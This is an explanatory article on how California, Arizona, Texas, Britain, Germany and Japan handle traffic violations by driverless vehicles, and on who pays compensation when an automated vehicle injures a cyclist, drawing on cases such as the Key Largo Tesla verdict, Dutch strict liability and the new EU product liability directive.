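A notice under California's new procedure carries no fine and puts no points on a licence, so it is not a ticket in the usual sense. It is still commonly called one, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can still dispute what happened.

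The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to correct. Under the law, no set number of notices triggers a particular sanction. Land Line, a trade publication for lorry drivers, reports criticism that the 2024 law did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The memo has since specified what happens when a company fails to report a notice, but not what happens when it receives one. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, argued that enough data would let the DMV track safety and adjust permits.

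The department does not appear to have published how many notices officers have issued since July, or what it did about them. Neither the statute nor the regulation's section on notices requires it to. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because a low number might mean that the vehicles drive well or that officers see little point in filling out a form that leads to no fine.

### Restricting or revoking a permit

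The DMV's main power over companies is its control of the permits they need to operate. By June 2026 it had used that power against two companies, according to the State Assembly paper. One of them, Pony AI, lost its driverless testing permit after one of its vehicles hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The DMV later let the company resume testing with a safety driver.

The other was Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back. A company can learn little from either case about how many red lights its vehicles can run before it loses a permit.

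Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to restrict a permit as well as suspend or revoke it. It can reduce the number of vehicles, shorten their hours of operation, require a person on board, or bar the vehicles from driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in certain weather. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it fixed the problem.

Suspension or revocation normally requires 30 days' written notice. The department can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard" or if the company misrepresented safety information. It can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of the driving system. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force until then. Inside Global Tech notes that the regulation does not define another ground for sanctions,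 "unreasonable risk", which gives the department considerable discretion.

The freeway ban of 17 November 2026 is the most prominent use of these powers so far. The DMV called Waymo's vehicles an imminent hazard on freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It is unclear whether any notices of noncompliance contributed to the ban. Unlike an outright suspension, the ban lets Waymo keep operating on city streets.

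The months before the ban show why it matters who decides that a fault is fixed. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and issued a recall in June after 13 construction-zone incidents, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). It began returning to freeways in Phoenix on 29 July, as *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Engadget, 2026) reports. Waymo made that decision itself, and by October its vehicles were entering closed lanes again.

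This time Waymo has to satisfy the DMV before it can return to freeways in California. It had also used freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It stopped voluntarily in those cities, so it can presumably decide when to resume there.

### Arizona and Texas: citing the company

Arizona treats the driving system as the driver for purposes of complying with traffic law. Since software cannot pay a fine, a company that wants to run vehicles without a human driver must submit a written statement accepting that it may receive a citation if a vehicle breaks the law. The legislature wrote this arrangement into statute in 2021, and it remains the basis for driverless operation in the state.

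This should avoid the problem in San Bruno, but police also need a practical way to use it. In June 2024 an officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo vehicle that had driven into an oncoming lane near a construction zone. According to the police record, the officer could not issue a citation to a computer. The law allowed police to cite the company, but the roadside procedure was designed for people with driving licences and evidently made that difficult.

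Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. A robotaxi company that owns its software is therefore clearly the operator. The law is less clear when a family buys an automated car, because the family might own the copy of the system in its car and so be ticketed for a mistake it could neither foresee nor prevent.

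Texas has since added a permit system under a 2025 law. Since late May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial vehicles without a human driver. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. So Texas, unlike California, can both act against a company's whole fleet and issue the company ordinary traffic citations.

### Britain: immunity for the user

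Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the situation of the family in that example. Under the Act, a vehicle can legally drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven while the self-driving feature is engaged.

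If such a car exceeds the speed limit on a motorway while its user reads a book, the user gets no ticket. The speeding counts as a "traffic infraction", which is roughly conduct that would be an offence if a human were driving. The regulator can therefore order the authorised entity to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Despite this immunity, the user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and where the car is parked. If the car meets conditions it cannot handle, it may prompt the user to take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. A user who sleeps through the prompt could then be responsible for what the car does next. The user therefore has to stay fit to drive, even if the car drives itself for most of the journey.

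Some vehicles, such as robotaxis, will have no user-in-charge. The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee them, while the authorised entity remains responsible for their driving. Dividing responsibility makes sense if one company develops the software and another runs the service, but it could lead to disputes, for example when a vehicle drives past a school bus after a remote operator has given it a wrong answer.

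None of this is fully in use yet. The government plans to have the main system working in the second half of 2027, so drivers in late 2026 cannot rely on the immunity. Pilot taxi and bus services fall under a separate permit scheme, which the government brought forward to spring 2026.

### Germany and Japan: duties without a driver

In Germany, responsibility depends on the kind of automation. If a car drives itself only until it requires the person at the wheel to take over, whoever activates the system legally remains the driver. For driverless vehicles, the 2021 law divides the duties among the manufacturer, the holder and the technical supervisor. The holder, usually the company that keeps and runs the vehicle, must maintain it, arrange the supervision and ensure compliance with traffic rules that do not concern the driving itself.

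The technical supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so if it runs a red light without requesting help, the supervisor has not necessarily failed in any duty. German traffic fines generally require a person at fault, so there may be nobody to fine for the violation. The authorities can still fine a holder who neglected a duty of their own, and they have power over the fleet through the vehicle's operating permit.

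Japan has gone furthest in removing the driver from the law. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has treated driverless operation as an activity separate from driving. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. If a vehicle breaks traffic law, the commission can instruct the company to take corrective measures. It can also suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. In urgent cases, the local police chief can suspend operation for up to 30 days.

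| Place | Who answers for the driving when there is no human driver | What the authorities can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer | Issue a notice without a fine; restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | Notices since July 2026 |
| Arizona | The company that certified the vehicle | Issue a traffic citation | In force since 2021 |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | Issue a citation; restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation | Authorisation required since May 2026 |
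| Britain | The authorised entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the vehicle | Order corrections, fine, suspend or withdraw the authorisation | Main system planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | Manufacturer, holder and supervisor, each for their own duties | Fine breaches of those duties; withdraw the permit | In force since 2021 |
| Japan | The permit holder | Order corrections; suspend or revoke the permit | In force since April 2023 |

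California's approach is closest to Japan's, since both rely on correction and permits. A developer operating in several of these places cannot assume that one compliance process will work in all of them. In Texas the company needs someone to receive and pay citations, while in California the same violation triggers a 72-hour deadline.

### Fine each violation or correct the fleet?

One argument for fines is fairness. A person fined for running a red light may reasonably object if a company is not fined when its vehicle does the same. Fines are also quick and predictable, and nobody has to show that a violation is part of a pattern.

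The effect of fines on a company depends on how often it gets caught. Suppose a stop in a restricted zone saves a robotaxi $2 worth of time, the fine is $115 and officers ticket one such stop in a hundred. Fines then average $1.15 per stop, so the company gains 85 cents each time. The city could make this unprofitable by raising the fine above $200. If it could instead use the company's logs of where its vehicles stopped to charge for every illegal stop, a fine slightly above $2 would be enough.

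Present fines seem to have little effect, since the number of tickets per vehicle in San Francisco appears to have risen. Austin's experience is similar on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports 83 parking citations since 2024, 64 of them for tow-away zones, and $9,325 in fines. The article attributes the repetition to a fault in the system rather than a series of separate mistakes. That seems likely, and if so, ticketing one vehicle does not correct the fault in the others unless the company acts.

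Licence points are also hard to apply to a fleet. A human driver in California can lose their licence after four points in a year. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about as far as 11,000 people would drive in the same period at 12,000 miles a year each. If each of those people got one ticket every ten years, they would collect 1,100 tickets a year. A fleet that drove as well as they did would pass a limit meant for one person within days. A company with only a few vehicles might stay below it all year, even if its software were much worse.

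A regulator would therefore have to set a limit on the rate of violations. Automated vehicle companies in California now report each commercial vehicle's quarterly mileage, so the DMV could at least calculate notices per million miles. For many rules, though, it would instead need to know how often the vehicles encountered a situation where the rule applied.

Correcting the fleet's software deals with the cause of a violation, and one update can reach thousands of vehicles. But the regulator has to find the pattern first, and the public bears the risk until the correction works. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones and school buses shows that the first correction may not be enough. If a violation endangers people, the regulator should therefore limit the vehicles' operation until it has evidence that the correction works.

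Routine violations such as illegal parking seem better suited to fines, provided enforcement catches enough of them. For dangerous driving, the threat to the permit matters much more than a fine, though a fine would still address the complaint about fairness. Texas already has the power to impose fines and to act against permits, and Britain will have both powers when its Act is fully in force.

California's notices carry no fine, but they could still be useful. After receiving one, the DMV can require the company to identify every incident of the same type, along with the software version, the contributing factors and the measures taken. If the San Bruno officers had been able to issue a notice in September 2025, the DMV could have asked Waymo to identify every illegal U-turn its vehicles had made.

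## Who pays when following or breaking a rule causes harm

Regulators can order a company to fix its software or stop operating its automated vehicles, but neither order compensates an injured person. Compensation comes through civil law, usually from an insurer, and the injured person generally has to show why someone else should pay.

Suppose an automated vehicle moves into the oncoming lane to pass the broken-down lorry and hits a cyclist coming the other way. The cyclist breaks a leg, which costs them 60,000 dollars or euros in medical bills and lost wages. Who pays depends on the country and on why the vehicle was in that lane.

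### The planner broke a rule

In the simplest case, the line is solid, no exception applies, and the planner crosses it to save time instead of waiting for the cyclist to pass. In the United States, the injured cyclist would probably claim negligence and would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. CALI's *Negligence*, a textbook chapter, suggests asking whether a precaution the defendant could have taken would have cost too much. Here the precaution was to wait. If not waiting carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $60,000 injury, the expected harm is $60, while waiting ten seconds costs about 6 cents of a passenger's time at $20 an hour.

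Many American courts also apply a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself prove a lack of care if the statute is meant to prevent this kind of accident and protect this kind of person. A ban on crossing the centre line meets both conditions. If the vehicle's registration had also lapsed, that violation would not prove a lack of care, because registration requirements are not meant to prevent collisions. In California, a violation that meets both conditions creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut, while in some other states it is only one piece of evidence.

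The shortcut becomes harder to use when no person is driving, because a company can argue that it isn't "the driver". *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a statute creating a legal category, the "computer driver", so that a court could judge the vehicle's driving as it would a person's.

Otherwise the cyclist may have to show that the vehicle was a defective product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out two tests that Florida's courts use. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A vehicle that drives at an oncoming cyclist probably fails the first test. For the second, the cyclist would need engineers to examine the planner and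 testify about a better one, which could easily cost more than $60,000. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) therefore argues that product liability should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

Claimants can plead several of these theories at once, as Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, written for plaintiffs' lawyers, recommends. Jenifer Hanki did so when she sued Waymo and its parent Alphabet in San Francisco in June 2025. Her *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* lists negligence and strict product liability, as well as battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

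### The stop sign in Key Largo

The most important recent verdict concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot only assists a driver, so McGee was responsible for obeying traffic law. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

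McGee settled with the victims' side. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, even though the human driver had committed the traffic violation. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge had ruled before the trial that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, including the two-lane road where the crash happened.

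The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla has appealed.

The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that industry custom did not include the features the victims' lawyers said were missing: a restriction on where Autopilot works, a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The argument is strongest for braking, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. It is weaker for the other two, because General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked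 only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver.

Several states have also backed Tesla. According to Electrek, they argue that the trial court failed to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. Whether the punitive award exceeds the cap depends on which compensation is counted. The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but about 1.6 times the full $129 million that the jury awarded for the victims' losses.

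If the same crash had involved an automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel, the company would presumably have borne most of the 67% of the blame that went to the distracted driver.

Other Tesla cases ended without a ruling. In June 2026 the company settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). It settled another case just before a jury could decide it (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*). Settlements compensate families but give later courts no guidance, and the Key Largo verdict concerns a driver-assistance system. So courts have largely yet to decide what a traffic violation by a driverless vehicle proves in a civil case.

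### It broke a rule to prevent something worse

Now suppose the vehicle was about to stop behind the lorry when a child ran out. It swerved over the solid line, missed the child and hit the cyclist.

American courts can excuse a violation if obeying the rule would have been more dangerous. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, a New York case from 1939, a car hit two people who were walking on the side of the road that the statute forbade. The court did not treat their choice of side as negligence, because traffic on the prescribed side was much heavier. By the same reasoning, if an automated vehicle crossed a lane line to avoid a child, the company could argue that crossing the line was safer than hitting the child.

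The excuse only stops the breach from automatically counting as negligence, so the cyclist can still argue that the swerve was careless. Courts are lenient with people in a sudden emergency because they have no time to think. A company has a weaker claim to that leniency, since its engineers decided months earlier how the planner should weigh a child against a cyclist. The leniency also does not cover an emergency that the defendant helped to create. If the child appeared 10 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h could have stopped in about 7 m, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it would have needed 16 m. A court could therefore decide that the careless act was driving at 50 km/h towards a lorry that blocked the view.

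If both the approach and the swerve were reasonable, the cyclist cannot recover damages under negligence law, despite having done nothing wrong. The doctrine of necessity sometimes leads to a fairer result. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and it damaged the dock. The court found the decision prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage. By analogy, a company whose vehicle injures a cyclist to save a child should compensate the cyclist. But American courts have applied this reasoning mainly to deliberate use of someone else's property, so the cyclist could not count on it.

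### It followed every rule

In this version, the law allows the vehicle to cross the line to pass an obstacle. It waits for a gap and passes at 30 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. It is dark, and the cyclist, who has no lights, turns out of a driveway straight into the vehicle's path.

Compliance with traffic law helps the company but is rarely a complete defence, because traffic rules set a minimum and reasonable care may require more. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall vehicle and that its own vehicle had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Driving at 17 mph was probably lawful on that street, but a jury could still ask whether it was too fast past parked cars when children were arriving at school.

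If the vehicle that hit the cyclist drove with all reasonable care and had no defect, the cyclist would get nothing in California. In the Netherlands, the owner would have to pay under Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act unless the crash was due to *force majeure*. Prakken explains that little qualifies. A technical defect in the vehicle does not, and unusual weather generally does not either. A mistake by a cyclist aged 14 or over qualifies only if the driving was blameless and the mistake was so improbable that the driver did not have to allow for it. Dutch courts do not consider it improbable that someone will cycle without lights, fail to give way or cross suddenly. If the cyclist is under 14, their behaviour must come close to deliberate recklessness to qualify.

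The cyclist's mistake can still reduce the payment, but since the early 1990s the Dutch Supreme Court has guaranteed victims aged 14 or over at least half of their damages and younger victims the full amount, unless the victim was almost deliberately reckless. The table compares this with the rules in two American states. California reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, while in Alabama any fault by an adult victim generally defeats a negligence claim.

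| Cyclist's share of the fault | California | Alabama | Netherlands, aged 14 or over | Netherlands, under 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 30% | 42,000 | 0 | 42,000 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 12,000 | 0 | at least 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | at least 30,000 | 60,000 |

Article 185 is based on the idea that motor vehicles are inherently dangerous and that their users accept the risk. Under it, the cyclist does not have to prove how the software works. In the earlier version with the child, the owner would also have to pay the cyclist, even if the swerve was sensible. The owner can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, which has to defend its planner against a fleet company or an insurer rather than an injured individual.

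German law similarly makes a vehicle's holder liable without fault, with liability capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident involving automated driving. Neither system covers everyone. Article 185, for example, does not apply to accidents between two motor vehicles.

### It obeyed a mistaken instruction

Suppose instead that a police officer waves the vehicle across the line without noticing the cyclist. The company has a good defence against the claim that crossing the line was unlawful, since the law required the vehicle to obey the officer. Its defence is much weaker if the vehicle's sensors had detected the cyclist, because a careful human driver would wait for the cyclist to pass, whatever the officer signalled. The officer may have been careless too, but American law often protects officials from claims over decisions made on duty, so the cyclist may recover little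 from the police.

Deciding who pays is simpler when a remote operator makes a mistake. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. If an operator employed by the company approves the manoeuvre without checking the camera image, the company pays whether the software or the operator was at fault. In the Austin case, where an operator wrongly answered that a school bus had no active signals, Waymo could hardly have avoided a claim from an injured student by blaming the operator. If another firm employs the operators, the two companies may dispute who pays, but the injured person should be able to sue both.

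If a car asks its user to take over one second before it reaches a cyclist, the manufacturer could try to blame the user for not reacting. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose rules for when responsibility passes from machine to human. They want to ensure that a complicated handover does not block claims over driving that would be negligent if a human did it.

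### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, a date that still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Because the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered products first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

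The directive treats software as a product. It also covers companies that develop a product for their own use, so a robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sells its vehicles. The cyclist could claim for the broken leg and the bicycle, but the lorry's owner could not claim for damage to the lorry because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The cyclist has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

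| What the cyclist shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | A defect |
| The vehicle did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
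| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these. The presumption about safety requirements could make traffic violations much more important, because EU approval requires compliance with traffic rules. The cyclist could argue that crossing the line unlawfully breached a mandatory safety requirement, which would work rather like negligence per se. The company could reply that approval does not require perfect compliance, so one violation does not show that the vehicle failed the requirement. Courts will have to decide whether a single violation is enough.

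To obtain evidence, the cyclist must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The company must then disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and a court can require the company to present it in an understandable form. Trade secrets are protected during the proceedings, but the company can't use them as a reason to withhold everything.

The directive includes a narrow defence for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. It would help a manufacturer if the law had required the vehicle to behave dangerously, but not if the vehicle had driven lawfully past the lorry at 50 km/h, since the law did not require that speed. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the vehicle was sound when sold if the defect came from a later update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.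 A third party's mistake, such as the officer's, does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective vehicle owes the cyclist, though the cyclist's own fault can.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a state is late, the cyclist cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. States may not make the rules generally stricter or looser, but they have some choice about the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, so a developer has to check the rule on that defence in each country. Older vehicles stay under the old directive, and a major software update to one may lead to a dispute about which rules apply. Article 185 and similar national rules continue to apply alongside the new ones.

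### How careful does a machine have to be?

Outside strict liability, responsibility depends on what counts as careful driving for software. Widen and Koopman would hold the company liable when its vehicle drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. Judges and juries already know this standard and can apply it without reading any code.

One objection is that this standard is too low. In the dark, a human driver might be excused for not seeing a cyclist without lights, while a laser scanner may detect the cyclist 60 m away. The standard should therefore require a vehicle to use the abilities it has. Companies may object that the standard is too strict, because it punishes individual mistakes by fleets that are safer overall. Koopman and Widen answer that a lower average risk is only one of several criteria, and that a vehicle must also avoid negligent driving and not shift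 risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people in a city, and automated vehicles injure 50, ten of them by running red lights. Those ten people have as good a claim as anyone hit by a human who ran a red light. The company still benefits from its safer driving, because it faces fewer claims.

A stricter proposal compares the vehicle with the best available system. If a competitor's vehicle would have stopped for the cyclist, this one should have too. That would push every company to improve. Some scholars would eventually hold human drivers to the machines' standard too. But one system may be better with cyclists and another at junctions, so a company could lose a case over any situation in which some rival does better. To prove this, the cyclist would also need the rival's confidential test data. Under the EU directive, a product isn't defective merely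 because a better one exists, which rules out the simplest version of this standard. A competitor's design can still be evidence that a safer alternative was feasible.

The third proposal would protect a company from liability if its vehicle complied with a certified set of rules. It offers developers the most certainty, which matters because they have to decide how the planner will behave years before any trial. However, it would also protect the company when the rules themselves were inadequate, for example because engineers had simplified them by using a formula that accepts an 11 m gap at 130 km/h or by leaving out cyclists. The injured person would then bear the cost of the certifier's mistakes, unless a public fund paid instead.

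The human standard seems the best of these for deciding individual crashes, provided it accounts for the vehicle's better sensors and reactions. Certified rules could serve as evidence of care. For pedestrians and cyclists, Dutch-style owner liability avoids most of the argument over fault.

### Rule rankings and logs as evidence

In the Key Largo case, data from the car showed that McGee had raised the speed to 62 mph himself, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025). The data supported Tesla's argument that he was to blame, but was not enough to clear the company. An automated vehicle records far more, including what it detected, which trajectories it considered and which rules its monitor checked. Prakken notes that the vehicle need not be able to explain itself in court if a log file records its internal actions.

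Suppose the log shows that the vehicle was travelling at 30 km/h when it detected the cyclist 40 m ahead. The monitor predicted a failure to give way, but the planner continued because its rulebook ranked progress above clearance. The vehicle needed only about 7 m to stop, so the log would be almost enough to prove the cyclist's case. If the log instead shows that the cyclist emerged from behind a van 5 m away, too close for the vehicle to stop, it is the company's best evidence.

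A ranking can also help either side. In the version with the child, the company could use it to show that the swerve followed a considered policy of protecting life before obeying lane markings. But the ranking is also written evidence of what the company chose. A ranking that put avoiding fault above reducing injury would be awkward to explain to a jury, and could support a claim for punitive damages if the company knew of the danger. Removing the ranking would not solve this, because a learned planner also makes trade-offs, and a company that cannot explain them may find it harder to show that it took care.

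Monitor logs from other journeys may matter even more than the log of the crash. If they record 300 earlier failures to give way to cyclists, for example, the company had reason to know about the fault. According to Inside Global Tech, California's 2026 rules require companies to submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, report violations of traffic law and prove that they can pay damages. Claimants may also try to use these documents in court.

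US federal courts and the EU directive treat recalls differently. The courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to fix their products. The directive lists a recall among the circumstances a court must consider when deciding whether a product was defective.

If the vehicle never detected a cyclist, its log will show an empty lane and full compliance, which seriously limits the log's value as evidence. Only the raw camera and laser data can show whether the cyclist was visible, so a company should preserve that data too after any crash. Under the new directive, a court could presume a defect if the company fails to disclose such evidence when required.
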